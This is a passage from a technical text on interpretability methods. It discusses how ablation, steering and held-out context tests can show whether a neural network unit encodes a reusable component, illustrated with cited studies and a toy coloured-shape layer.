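Ambiguous words provide natural examples of shared units. A neuron that fires for "bank" in texts about lenders and in texts about rivers may encode two unrelated concepts or a single reusable component, the word itself. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, collected sentences for two senses of each word and measured, in standard deviations, the gap between a neuron's average activations on the two sets. They called a neuron sense-selective if the gap was above 2, and sense-blind if the neuron was active and the gap was below 0.5.

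They then replaced a group of neurons' activations at the ambiguous word with dataset averages, in all layers at once, and measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. These are the results for GPT-2, with 53 words and 142 neurons in each group:

| Neurons replaced | Selective for sense A | Selective for sense B | Sense-blind | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
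| Perplexity change, sense A | +0.55 | +0.10 | −0.07 | −0.64 |
| Perplexity change, sense B | −0.10 | +2.62 | +0.17 | −0.32 |
| Specificity (gap between the two) | 0.66 | 2.52 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

Ait Hou and Hwa report that sense-selective ablation was 6.6 times as specific as sense-blind ablation. This matches the average of the sense-A and sense-B values (0.66 and 2.52) divided by the sense-blind value (0.24), so most of it comes from sense B. The sense-A result is weak on its own because replacing random neurons changed sense-A perplexity by 0.64, more than replacing the sense-A neurons did. In tests of single words at one layer, sense-selective ablation was 5.5 times as specific for "match" and 12 times as specific for "light".

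The sense-blind neurons matter most for the question of shared units, because they are active in both contexts. Simple classifiers could identify the word from these neurons 85% of the time but its sense only 42% of the time, which fits a component for the word form. The ablation adds little evidence, because the two changes in perplexity are too close to zero to have a reliable direction. They can't establish that later layers use the neurons in the same way for both senses. Because perplexity is a single number, it also doesn't show which predictions got worse.

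An older experiment came closer to the full test. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) made images from every combination of three layouts, three shapes and two kinds of stroke. They gave each of the 18 combinations an invented name, such as "dax", and tested five image networks. To remove a concept such as layout, they found the direction in the representation that best separated the layouts and removed the variation along it.

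If the networks represented layout as a separate part, removing it should have had two effects. First, a classifier for layout should have failed while classifiers for shape and stroke still worked. The networks largely passed this test. Second, the accuracy of the object-naming classifier on layout should have fallen to chance, which was one in three. All five networks failed this test, because accuracy on the removed concept stayed far above chance. Removing more directions damaged every concept, including those that Lovering and Pavlick meant to keep.

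They couldn't tell whether the representation or the ablation was at fault. They raise the possibility that the networks represent "dax" as a whole as well as its parts, and that the naming classifier uses only the whole. In a top-k layer, setting a unit to zero removes all of its contribution, so incomplete removal can't explain a small loss, but the network may still have the same information elsewhere.

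### What a failed test looks like

A1 in the aligned layer can represent red and still fail this test for several reasons. The table gives invented changes in the red logit for its four objects. The cosine uses only contexts with a non-zero effect.

| Situation | Circle | Square | Triangle | Star | Mean cosine | Unit share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing interferes | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 100% |
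| circles and squares have another source of red | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 50% |
| later layers compensate by varying amounts | −0.9 | −0.6 | −0.3 | +0.2 | 0 | 49% |
| the substituted value is sometimes above the unit's own | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −0.33 | 0% |

When compensation varies, a good component unit gets the same cosine as the scrambled unit. One small positive effect is enough to cause this, because the cosine gives a change of 0.2 as much weight as a change of 0.9. The vectors themselves distinguish the two units, because in every row of the table only the red logit changes, whereas removing the scrambled unit lowers the logit of a different colour each time. In a principal component analysis without centring, a single direction accounts for all the squared change in each row of the table, and for 25% in the scrambled layer.

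This check requires a network with more than two possible answers. If the network can only output "red" or "not red", every effect lies on the same line, and a code-bit unit can produce exactly the pattern in the last row.

### Copies and self-repair

Removing A1 changes nothing if another unit also carries red and later layers treat an object as red when either unit is active, so a zero loss isn't evidence for a code bit. If this happens in all four contexts, the effect vectors are all zero and their cosine is undefined.

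Networks can also compensate for a missing part without having an exact copy of it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with 7 billion parameters as it recalled facts. They replaced the output of one attention layer, which moves information between words, with its output on 15 other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then added more to the model's preferred answer than before, even though nobody had trained the model with parts switched off. A layer's direct contribution to the answer was a poor guide to how much the answer lost without that layer.

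Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this effect on ordinary text, one attention head at a time. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct word's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in what the head itself adds to that logit. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers had some self-repair. The amount varied widely from word to word, even for the same head, and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so that the model did better without it.

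Some of the repair comes from a normalisation step that rescales the model's running total before the final logits. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the rescaling amplifies whatever is left. Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate is that this repairs about 30% of a head's direct effect. Another source is what they call anti-erasure. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and this causes a later neuron to subtract $0.7x$, the net gain is $0.3x$. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. The neurons involved change with the text. For one head, no single neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of the words examined.

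Repair by later layers makes a component unit look inconsistent only when the proportion repaired differs between contexts. If later layers always made up for 70% of the loss, every effect vector would shrink by the same factor and both scores would stay at their maximum. Comparing the loss with the unit's direct contribution shows how much repair there was but not what the unit encodes, because a unit with fixed outgoing weights makes the same direct contribution at a given activation in every context. Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing the normalisation step or avoiding zero ablation, which can change the scaling most.

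Testing one unit at a time can't detect a backup that is completely inactive in the intact network. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, proved that such a backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as an irrelevant part. Their main example is a known circuit in GPT-2 that completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads copy the name. Removing all three changed the lead of "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads compensated. Earlier researchers had identified those eight, and Gong and colleagues tested whether they could find them again by measuring how much each head's ablation effect grew once the original three were gone. Ranked this way, a backup came above a non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 60% when the ranking used ablation effects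 in the intact model.

### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of what looks like repair was already there before the ablation. They asked four language models to judge statements true or false, using pairs that differed in a single fact. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict.

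Suppose a core neuron has activation $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner. The midpoint is $m = (a+a')/2$ and the contrast is $\Delta = a'-a$. Setting the neuron to any value $v$ is then a dose

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, 0 sets it to the midpoint between the two statements' activations, and −1 sets it to the partner's value. If a neuron's activation is 3.0 on a true statement and 1.0 on its false partner, the midpoint is 2.0 and each unit of dose changes the activation by 1.0. Setting the neuron to zero is then a dose of −2, well past the value for the false statement. If the activations are 3.0 and 2.0 instead, zero is a dose of −5. Both interventions set the neuron to zero, but the second is much stronger relative to the difference between the true and false activations.

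Ahmad and colleagues then looked at *downstream directions*, meaning neurons and other fixed output directions in later layers. At each dose they measured how much the verdict depended on a direction $r$, by replacing its activation with its value on the partner statement and recording how far the correct answer's lead fell. Between +1 and −1, this contribution followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

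The constant $\text{own}_r$ is what the direction contributes at the midpoint, and the slope $\gamma_r$ is how strongly its contribution depends on the core. A direction is a *counterweight* if its slope is negative and a *relay* if its slope is positive. For example, if $\text{own}_r$ is 0.2 and $\gamma_r$ is −0.5, the direction contributes −0.3 in the intact model, 0.2 at the midpoint and 0.7 after a full swap. On the straight-line account, the opposition weakens in proportion to the core's signal and nothing switches on, but someone who measured the direction only before and after an ablation would conclude that it had switched from opposing the verdict to supporting it.

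Of the 81 downstream directions that the core could affect, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero: 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested it at +½ and −½. The predictions missed by a median of 9% of each direction's range, and the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model. Beyond −1 the responses levelled off, so the law doesn't extend to large doses.

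This is good evidence against a sudden switch in these directions. But it comes from one true-or-false task, and the researchers chose the directions because their outputs promoted or suppressed words about truth. They say they can't rule out parts that activate only after an ablation. In the GPT-2 name circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, all seven as counterweights, and the other three may need another explanation.

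The consistency test is affected mainly because standard ablations give different doses in different contexts. Zero ablation gives a dose of $2m/\Delta$, which depends on the pair. Mean ablation gives an average dose near 0 if the reference set is balanced, but the dose for an individual pair can be far from 0, and it reached 5.1 in size in these experiments. *Resample ablation* replaces the unit's value with its value on a randomly chosen donor input. In a balanced set, about half the donors come from the same class and leave the unit almost unchanged, while the rest come from the opposite class and give a full swap. Some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found between words could therefore come from the random donors, though nobody has measured how much.

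The coloured-shape layer is too simple for this to matter much. A1 is active for 4 of 16 objects, so its mean is 0.25, and mean ablation lowers red by 0.75 for every red object. With a random donor from the other 15 objects, the loss is 1 for 12 donors and 0 for the other three. In a real layer, though, a red unit might have an activation of 3.0 for circles and 1.0 for stars. Replacing both with an average of 2.0 lowers red for circles and raises it for stars, which is the failure in the last row of the table of failures. Dividing each effect by the signed change in activation gives the same result in both contexts if the response is linear. It is safer to choose the substituted value separately for each context so that the activation changes by the same amount in each.

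### Which value to substitute

The substituted value also determines what the experimenter removes. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads, splits a head's output into a reference average and a part that varies with the input, and notes that zero ablation removes both while mean ablation removes only the varying part. A unit with nearly the same value on every input can be essential to the network without distinguishing one input from another.

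In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) found a group of neurons like this. A small language model answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options, A and B. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the correct option's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons made almost no difference. Zeroing the same selected neurons cut the lead by 24% on ten new questions. But replacing their activations with values from other questions, or with an average, had almost no effect. The activations typically varied by only 0.12 around a level of about 2.5. The correct option's lead depended on these activations, but Yavuz found no sign that they carried information about a particular question.

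The readout made the result look more consistent than it was. The correct option was A in some questions and B in others, so if Yavuz had measured A's lead over B throughout, zeroing the neurons would have lowered that lead when A was correct and raised it when B was correct. These neurons seem to strengthen whatever answer the model is giving, and that answer isn't an attribute of the input.

Zero ablation can also make a part that does carry information look unimportant. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, compare zeroing with swapping in the value from a matched input. For each intervention they compute

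$$ST = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-Y')^2\big]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

where $Y$ is the correct answer's lead before the intervention and $Y'$ its lead afterwards. They then subtract the zeroing score from the swapping score. A positive result means that the wrong information does more damage than none. On factual questions in GPT-2, the first feed-forward layer came 9th, 11th and 13th out of 24 parts on three standard measures of importance, but first by their method. Its swapping score was 2.31 times its zeroing score. The coloured-shape layer has a simple version of this. Removing red from a red circle reduces red's lead over green from 1 to 0, while swapping red for green reduces it to −1.

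The choice of replacement value doesn't always change the conclusion. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that zero, mean and swapped values all gave the same pattern of task-specific damage in a 32-billion-parameter model. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) removed a set of important parts and found that zero, mean and resample ablation agreed to within seven percentage points. But when Oskin kept only those parts and replaced the rest of the model, 33% of predictions survived with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values.

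Zero is a more natural replacement value in a top-k layer than in most others, because each unit is already at zero for most inputs. It still makes sense to run both zeroing and swapping. If zeroing causes a large loss and swapping causes none, the unit probably supplies something constant.

A consistent loss can also come from a part that every task needs. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, identified the most important parts of five language models for each of 1,000 examples in each of six tasks. When the parts were attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, a median of 89% of those important for one example were also important for at least half of the task's examples. But with the same method of ranking parts, removing a task's own set hurt that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's set. Individual neurons were much more specific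 to their task, but only about 4% of those important for one example were also important for at least half of the task's other examples. Testing A1 therefore also requires a readout for something unrelated to colour, such as shape. Removing A1 should lower the readout for red and leave the one for shape unchanged.

### Ceilings and units that matter only when amplified

A later layer with a ceiling can hide a loss in much the same way as a copy. Suppose the network computes

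$$\text{red} = \min(1,\; A_1 + r)$$

where $r$ is evidence for red from other units. With A1 at 1, removing it costs 1 when $r$ is 0, 0.5 when $r$ is 0.5, and nothing when $r$ is 1. Switching from probabilities to logits won't help, because the ceiling comes earlier in the network. The pattern to look for is a loss that shrinks as the other evidence grows. Removing the unit in steps also exposes the ceiling. With $r$ at 0.5, lowering A1 from 1 to 0.5 changes nothing, and lowering it from 0.5 to 0 costs 0.5.

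Counting only whether the answer changes creates a similar problem, even if the network has no ceiling. Removing a unit that adds 2 logits to an answer's lead will change the answer if the lead is 1, but not if it is 3. Yavuz found something like this in questions that required two steps of reasoning. In 28 cases, replacing 12 neurons changed the answer. Two separate subsets of the 12 could each change the answer alone in 13 of the 15 cases with a lead below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data, so the exact numbers are less reliable than the general point that a model's confidence affects which neurons look necessary.

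Ablation also tests only the part of a unit's range between its current value and the substitute. Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, grouped neurons in two small language models by the number of distinct sparse-autoencoder features strongly connected to them. Neurons with more connections generally affected the output more. But compared with neurons that had fewer connections, some neurons with over 500 affected the output less when silenced and far more when amplified.

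One possible explanation is that these neurons were only weakly active to begin with. If a unit has an activation of 0.05 and adds 4 to a logit per unit of activation, removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, while raising its activation to 2 adds 7.8. The losses would then be small wherever the activation is small. Dividing the loss by the activation recovers the 4 in principle, but an error of 0.1 in the measured loss becomes an error of 2 in the result. Alternatively, later layers may respond only when the unit's activation passes some threshold. The loss then stays near zero even after dividing, and no ablation from a low starting value will reveal what the unit does.

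## Raising the unit: does it push the output the same way everywhere?

Ablating a unit changes nothing on inputs where the unit is inactive, so it can't show whether activating A1, the red unit, on a green square would push the output towards red. Steering can test this by raising A1 on that input. If A1 is a reusable component for red, raising it should push the output towards red whatever else the input contains.

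### Doses, contexts and slopes

The experimenter first records the unit's activation on a large sample of ordinary inputs and picks several doses within its natural range, such as the 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of its non-zero values. In a top-k layer, very small doses can be as unnatural as very large ones, because a unit with a tiny score would rarely be selected. The experimenter then takes contexts in which the unit is normally silent, sets it to each dose after the selection step so that it doesn't displace another unit, and records the readout.

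The cleanest test in a language model is to hold the text fixed and measure the logits for the next word. If the model writes freely, its first steered word becomes part of the context for the next one, so a change in the first sentence can determine the topic of a whole passage.

Each context gives a curve of readout against dose and, where the curve is roughly straight, a slope. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) shows one way to estimate it. The researchers measured every scenario at 11 steering strengths, fitted one regression that let each scenario have its own starting level, and resampled whole scenarios to get an interval for the slope. Resampling scenarios is the right choice, since 11 readings from one scenario are not 11 independent pieces of evidence. But their regression gives all scenarios the same slope, and a test for component units has to let the slope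 vary:

$$y_{ck} = \beta_0 + b_c + (\beta_1 + s_c)\,d_k + \varepsilon_{ck}$$

Here $y_{ck}$ is the readout in context $c$ at dose $d_k$, $b_c$ is the context's starting level, $\beta_1$ is the average slope, $s_c$ is the difference between the context's slope and that average, and $\varepsilon_{ck}$ is noise. For a component unit, $\beta_1$ should be large compared with the spread of $s_c$ across contexts.

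In the coloured-shape layer, A1 is silent for 12 of the 16 objects. Setting it to 1 in the aligned layer raises the red logit by 1 for all 12. In the scrambled layer, it switches on the conjunction between A1 and whichever B unit is active, so the colour that rises depends on that partner:

| Active partner | Contexts | Aligned layer | Scrambled layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 3 | red +1 | red +1 |
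| B2 | 3 | red +1 | green +1 |
| B3 | 3 | red +1 | blue +1 |
| B4 | 3 | red +1 | yellow +1 |

The red slope in the aligned layer is 1 in every context. In the scrambled layer, it is 1 in three contexts and 0 in nine, for an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The scrambled A1 also has an average slope of 0.25 for green, blue and yellow, as does every other unit in that layer for all four colours. Someone could still make A1 seem to mean red by truthfully reporting that raising it raises red on average, and printing a context with B1 as the example. A report therefore has to give the spread along with the average, and the best example is close to worthless as evidence.

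The steered object may not come out red. A green square in the aligned layer still has its green unit active, so setting A1 to 1 leaves red and green tied. The experimenter can switch the green unit off, or measure the change in the red logit instead of the winning answer. A larger dose would also break the tie, but it would push A1 outside its natural range.

Comparing contexts at a single dose can mislead even when the push does much the same thing in all of them. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, steered language models across the whole range of doses, both in ordinary chat and in an agent setting where the model uses tools over several turns. The steering used directions computed from contrasting examples, not single units. An earlier summary of the difference was one ratio, the effect in the agent setting divided by the effect in chat. In all five cases that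 Pinto could score, this ratio was above 1 at some doses and below 1 at others. For one model it ranged from 10.05 to 0.84.

In these five cases the fitted curves levelled off at almost the same height in both settings, within 0.012 of each other. The dose needed to get halfway usually differed, and for that model it was 33.0 in chat and 20.6 in the agent setting. Pinto drew on *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, whose simplified model predicts an S-shaped response that shifts along the dose axis depending on the context. So a component unit could have quite different slopes across contexts at one fixed dose and still push the output in the same direction, up to the same ceiling, in every context. When responses are curved, it is better to report the direction, half-way dose and ceiling for each context than a single slope.

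### Steering single neurons

Takahashi and colleagues steered neurons in the top-k language model itself (k = 64) rather than units in a separate autoencoder. They chose neurons that responded to narrow, related sets of words and labeled each one by hand based on the words that activated it most. They then added a fixed offset to a neuron's score and had the model continue a single story prompt, "Once upon a time".

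Without steering, the story was about two brothers. Raising the "history" neuron made it about people whom the Romans and Greeks called primitive, and raising the "science" neuron added scientists. Raising the "work" neuron produced a power plant and a huge engine, which fits the label only loosely, and raising the "number" neuron produced a string of number words with almost no grammar.

This is decent evidence that one unit in a top-k layer can change the output, and roughly in the direction its label suggests. It doesn't test whether the effect is consistent across contexts. There was only one prompt, and Takahashi and colleagues chose offsets of 5 to 30 because these had the most pronounced effects. We can't tell from the continuation of a fairy tale whether the "history" neuron would also bring history into a recipe or a business letter, or whether it needs other neurons that story openings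 happen to activate.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) comes closer to a proper dose series, though in an ordinary model without top-k layers. The researchers multiplied the activation of one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, which seemed to help the model name state capitals, by 0, 0.25, 0.5 and so on up to 2. They did this for 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and tracked the probabilities of the capital, the state and the original city. Over this range, the top answer flipped from the capital to the state for most of the questions.

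The neuron therefore has a similar role across many states. But the questions all had the same form, so the rest of the computation was probably similar too. Multiplying an activation of zero has no effect, so this design also can't test contexts where the neuron is inactive.

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) required a minimum level of consistency before interpreting a feature. In *Many Are My Names*, they studied how a model represents itself as an assistant, a role-play character or a storyteller. They steered each autoencoder feature up and down on 12 fixed prompts, four for each of these settings, and generated three outputs per prompt in each direction, or 72 per feature. Another language model judged which outputs showed the effect. Each combination of setting and direction had 12 outputs, and they kept a feature only if at least 10 of the 12 showed the effect in two or more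 of the six combinations.

This is much better than printing the best output, but weaker than the number 72 suggests. The 12 outputs in each combination come from only four prompts, and the two combinations could be the upward and downward pushes on those same four. The dose, chosen to make the effects easy to judge, was also twice the feature's largest recorded activation.

### Concept granularity, and the search for a layer and strength

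When steering works in some contexts and not in others, the experimenter may have pushed in the wrong place or with the wrong force. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, argue that this happens often. They studied 20 concepts, such as "humorous" and "maritime", in three language models. For each concept, they wrote a definition, which a language model used to generate 100 questions and 5 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair encouraging the behaviour and the other discouraging it. They combined every pair with every question and subtracted the activations within each pair, which gave 500 difference vectors per layer, and they steered with the average.

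They then asked why the 500 vectors disagreed. On average, the prompt pair accounted for 16% of the variance in direction and the question for 42%. The other 42% was specific to particular combinations of prompt pair and question, though it also includes any noise, since there was only one vector per combination. The direction for "humorous" therefore depends a good deal on the question.

Their measure of this, *concept granularity*, is the average similarity of vectors from the same question divided by the average similarity of all the vectors. If these averages are 0.6 and 0.5, granularity is 1.2, and vectors from the same question are more similar than vectors overall. Concepts with higher granularity tended to need more trials to get within 5% of the best result found (r = 0.44), and their best results tended to be worse (r = −0.46).

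Robertson and colleagues used an optimiser to try 50 combinations of layer and strength, scoring each by how strongly the text expressed the concept and how coherent it was. Useful layers differed between concepts. For the Golden Gate Bridge in a small Gemma model, steering at layers 13 or 20 scored 46 to 48 out of 100, while searches that reached layers 24 and 25 scored 53 to 59. Limiting the search to the 15 layers where the difference vectors agreed best cut the average number of trials from 13.7 to 8.2 and barely lowered the final score. Because useful layers vary, an experimenter learns very little about a concept from seeing little effect at one middle layer and one strength.

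Some failures, but not all, happen because the search missed a better direction. Even after extended search, granularity accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the best result (correlation −0.46), and attempts to build a better single direction for the most context-dependent concepts brought little improvement.

Robertson and colleagues steered averaged directions, so their results may not fully carry over to single units. A unit sits in one layer and has one fixed outgoing vector, which leaves only the dose to search. If it has no effect at any natural dose, a poor choice of layer can't explain the failure. Robertson and colleagues' variance split also describes how the concept's direction varies between questions before steering, whereas the test for a component unit must measure how the *effect* of one fixed push varies.

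An experimenter can still usefully borrow the crossed design by raising the unit in every combination of two context variables and splitting the variance of its effects in the same way. In the scrambled layer, grouping A1's 12 effects by the active B unit accounts for all of their variation, which indicates that A1's effect depends on which B unit it is paired with.

### How a component unit can fail

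Steering too strongly can weaken the behaviour it is meant to produce. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) tested steering directions for 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20. The behaviour typically became stronger at low to moderate strengths and then weaker, while coherence and relevance fell across the whole range. A straight line fitted to such a curve can have a slope near zero or negative, even though the direction works well at low strengths.

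Pinto found a case in which this would have reversed the conclusion. One model's response in the agent setting rose to 0.995 at dose 30, then fell to about zero at dose 43 because the text itself had broken down. The half-way dose was 20.4 higher in the agent setting than in chat according to the fitted curve, but 3.6 lower when read directly from where each response crossed one half. Pinto excluded the case.

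Looking only at logits would miss this sort of damage. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at standard strengths. A strength of 8 shifted the logit difference for almost all prompts, but often made the text incoherent or off-topic. Automatic checks of the text can also miss the damage. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) found that the usual detectors, which look for loops and odd lengths, flagged no broken text in some conditions where the variety of words had dropped to a third of normal. Even random directions of matched strength reduced variety by about a third, so a random control is needed to separate the unit's effect from the effect of strong steering in general.

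A unit may respond reliably to red and still have little effect on the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) separates input features, which mainly capture patterns in the input, from output features, which mainly affect the output. An input feature may still be a real step in the computation, but it might affect the output only when later layers combine it with something else, or those layers might already get the same information from another source.

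*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tested a version of this for whole layers. At layer 15 of a 26-layer model, a small trained network could recover the right answer for over 70% of prompts in each of five types of task, such as naming the country a capital belongs to. The model's output weights, applied directly to that layer, recovered none of the answers, and steering there had no effect. Steering worked at later layers, where the output weights could recover the answer. In another test, steering at such a layer redirected prompts about London to Paris, while steering at the middle layer had no effect.

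A zero slope at the output is therefore weak evidence that a unit in an early or middle layer doesn't encode a reusable component. The unit still hasn't passed the test, though, because the definition requires later layers to use it. The experimenter has to look for that use somewhere before the output.

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) steered a feature labelled "mentions of tennis and related terms" while Llama 3.1 completed "My favorite sport is". The unsteered answer was baseball. It changed to soccer at a steering coefficient of 1, and to tennis only at 2. They consider this a sign that steering is hard to control, and say the cause is unclear.

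It need not mean that the feature has an inconsistent effect. Suppose it adds 2.5 to the tennis logit and 1 to the soccer logit for each unit of coefficient, because soccer is a related sport, and leaves baseball alone:

| Coefficient | Baseball | Soccer | Tennis | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 | baseball |
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 | soccer |
| 2 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 | tennis |

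These logits are invented, but they show that perfectly straight responses can pass through soccer on the way to tennis. Recording the tennis logit at each dose would settle whether this is what happened. (The model also sampled its words with some randomness, so chance may have played a part.)

Other cases look more serious. When a feature for the effects of coffee on health was raised, the output named coffee as the favourite drink at a coefficient of 5 but began with tea at 6 and 8, and by 8 the grammar was failing. Raising a feature for pigeons changed the example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin at coefficients of 2, 5 and 10. Even the higher coefficients didn't produce a pigeon, so "pigeon" was probably the wrong label. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe a feature whose label seems to hold only near one dose. Its strongest examples were an AI disclaiming human qualities,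 but raising it removed the disclaimers and, at a moderate dose, replaced them with a contemplative philosopher's voice. Only a minority of those samples were fully coherent, though a feature in a second model showed a cleaner switch.

Ronge and colleagues chose their examples to expose problems, so we can infer little from them about how common those problems are. They point out that the same applies to demonstrations chosen because they worked.

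**On some inputs, steering has the opposite of the intended effect.** *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) introduced the term "anti-steerable" for these inputs and found that they made up almost half of the inputs in many of its datasets. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that 29–43% of inputs were anti-steerable across several ways of building the vectors, even though each kind worked on average. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also found that the effect varied widely between samples and reversed on some.

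Some reversals that look like strong evidence of a code bit are instead caused by the answer labels. The tests were multiple-choice, and the 2024 paper found that the effect of steering depended partly on whether the desired answer was labelled A or B. For instance, a vector might add 1 to the desired answer's score and 2 to the score of whichever answer is labelled A. If the desired answer is A, its lead grows by 3. If it is B, its lead shrinks by 1. When the two cases are equally common, the average is a gain of 1, so the vector seems to work even though its effect reverses in half of the contexts.

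Raising a unit with these effects increases A's lead over B by 3 in one case and by 1 in the other. Because the lead never reverses, the unit would not be an arbitrary code bit. The experimenter tested for the wrong attribute. Randomising the letters is necessary but only balances the bias across contexts, so experimenters should also report the effects separately for each letter.

A unit can also perform the same operation in every text but favour different words each time. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, call a feature pointer-like if it supports an operation such as copying an earlier word. Raising a copying unit would push the output towards "Paris" in one text and "seven" in another. The unit would look like a code bit if we measured its effect on a fixed list of words. To see that the effect is consistent, we need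 a readout such as "the word that followed last time".

### How a code bit can seem to steer

The most worrying false pass occurs when every test prompt activates the same partner units. Suppose an experimenter raises the scrambled A1 on a green triangle, a blue star and a yellow square. All three objects activate B1, although their different colours and shapes make them look like a varied set of contexts. A1 and B1 together encode a red circle, so red rises by 1 every time and A1 gets the same perfect score as a true red unit.

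Adding more prompts won't help if they all activate the same partner units. A thousand story openings may all activate the same few units for fiction, the past tense and the start of a text, and a code bit that means "history" only when those units are active would steer the output in all thousand. The experimenter should choose contexts by which units are active, not just by how the inputs look. This is easy in a top-k layer, because the list of active units is short and exact. Two contexts that share 60 of their 64 active units are nearly the same context, however different the sentences seem.

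Overdriving the unit creates another false pass. The conjunction units in the scrambled layer compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(A_i + B_j - 1)$, so at a dose of 1, A1 switches on only the conjunction whose B unit is active. At a dose of 3, it switches on all four of its conjunctions, raising the one with the active B unit to 3 and the others to 2. The red, green, blue and yellow logits then rise by (3, 2, 2, 2) when B1 is active and by (2, 3, 2, 2) when B2 is active. The cosine between these two effects is 0.95, compared with 0 at a dose of 1.

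Most of that agreement is a rise of 2 in every logit, which doesn't change the softmax output. Subtracting the average logit removes this rise and brings the cosine down to −⅓. But in a larger network, an overdriven unit might raise the logits of a few related words everywhere instead of all words equally, and subtracting the average wouldn't reveal the problem. Repeating the test at doses the unit reaches on its own is a better safeguard.

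## Predicting the unit's effect in combinations left out of the estimate

A reusable unit should have the same effect in a new combination as it had in earlier ones. The most direct test is the *held-out context test*, in which the experimenter estimates the unit's effect from some combinations and checks the estimate against others that were left out. Because the experimenter commits to a prediction before seeing the result, they can't invent a label afterwards that happens to fit every effect.

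### Three contexts to predict a fourth

To test A1 in the coloured-shape layer, the experimenter sets aside the objects that activate B4. For each of the other three B units, they take the object that activates both that unit and A2, set A2 to 0 and A1 to 1 after the selection step, and record the colour the network now reports.

| Partner | Aligned layer | Scrambled layer |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | green circle becomes red | green triangle becomes red |
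| B2 | green square becomes red | red star becomes green |
| B3 | green triangle becomes red | yellow circle becomes blue |
| B4 (left out) | green star becomes red | blue square becomes yellow |

The rule is to predict the colour that came up most often, choosing at random if there is a tie. In the aligned layer this gives red, which is correct. In the scrambled layer red, green and blue each came up once, but the answer is yellow, so any choice is wrong. Across every A unit and every left-out partner, the rule is right in all 16 cases in the aligned layer and in none in the scrambled layer. Each row of a Latin square contains each colour once, so the fourth colour is never among the three already seen.

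Zero out of 16 is worse than guessing, which would get about four right. Predicting "the colour that hasn't come up yet" would get a perfect score in the scrambled layer. But that prediction exploits a pattern in the whole grid and gives no evidence about whether A1 is reused, so the experimenter has to choose the rule "same effect as before" in advance. If the 16 objects had been assigned to pairs at random, this rule would be right about 19% of the time, which is a fairer baseline for an arbitrary code that a network has learned.

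With logits, the experimenter can predict each effect vector $e_c$ from the average $\bar e_{-c}$ of the vectors in the other contexts:

$$H = 1 - \frac{\sum_c \lVert e_c - \bar e_{-c}\rVert^2}{\sum_c \lVert e_c\rVert^2}$$

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the average does no better than predicting no effect. When A1 is removed, the aligned layer scores 1. In the scrambled layer, the average over the other three contexts predicts that the yellow star will lose a third of a point each of red, green and blue. It actually loses a full point of yellow, so the squared error is 4/3, compared with 1 for predicting no effect, and the score is −⅓.

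This score is closely related to the unit share from the ablation test. With $C$ contexts,

$$H = 1-\left(\frac{C}{C-1}\right)^2(1-\text{unit share})$$

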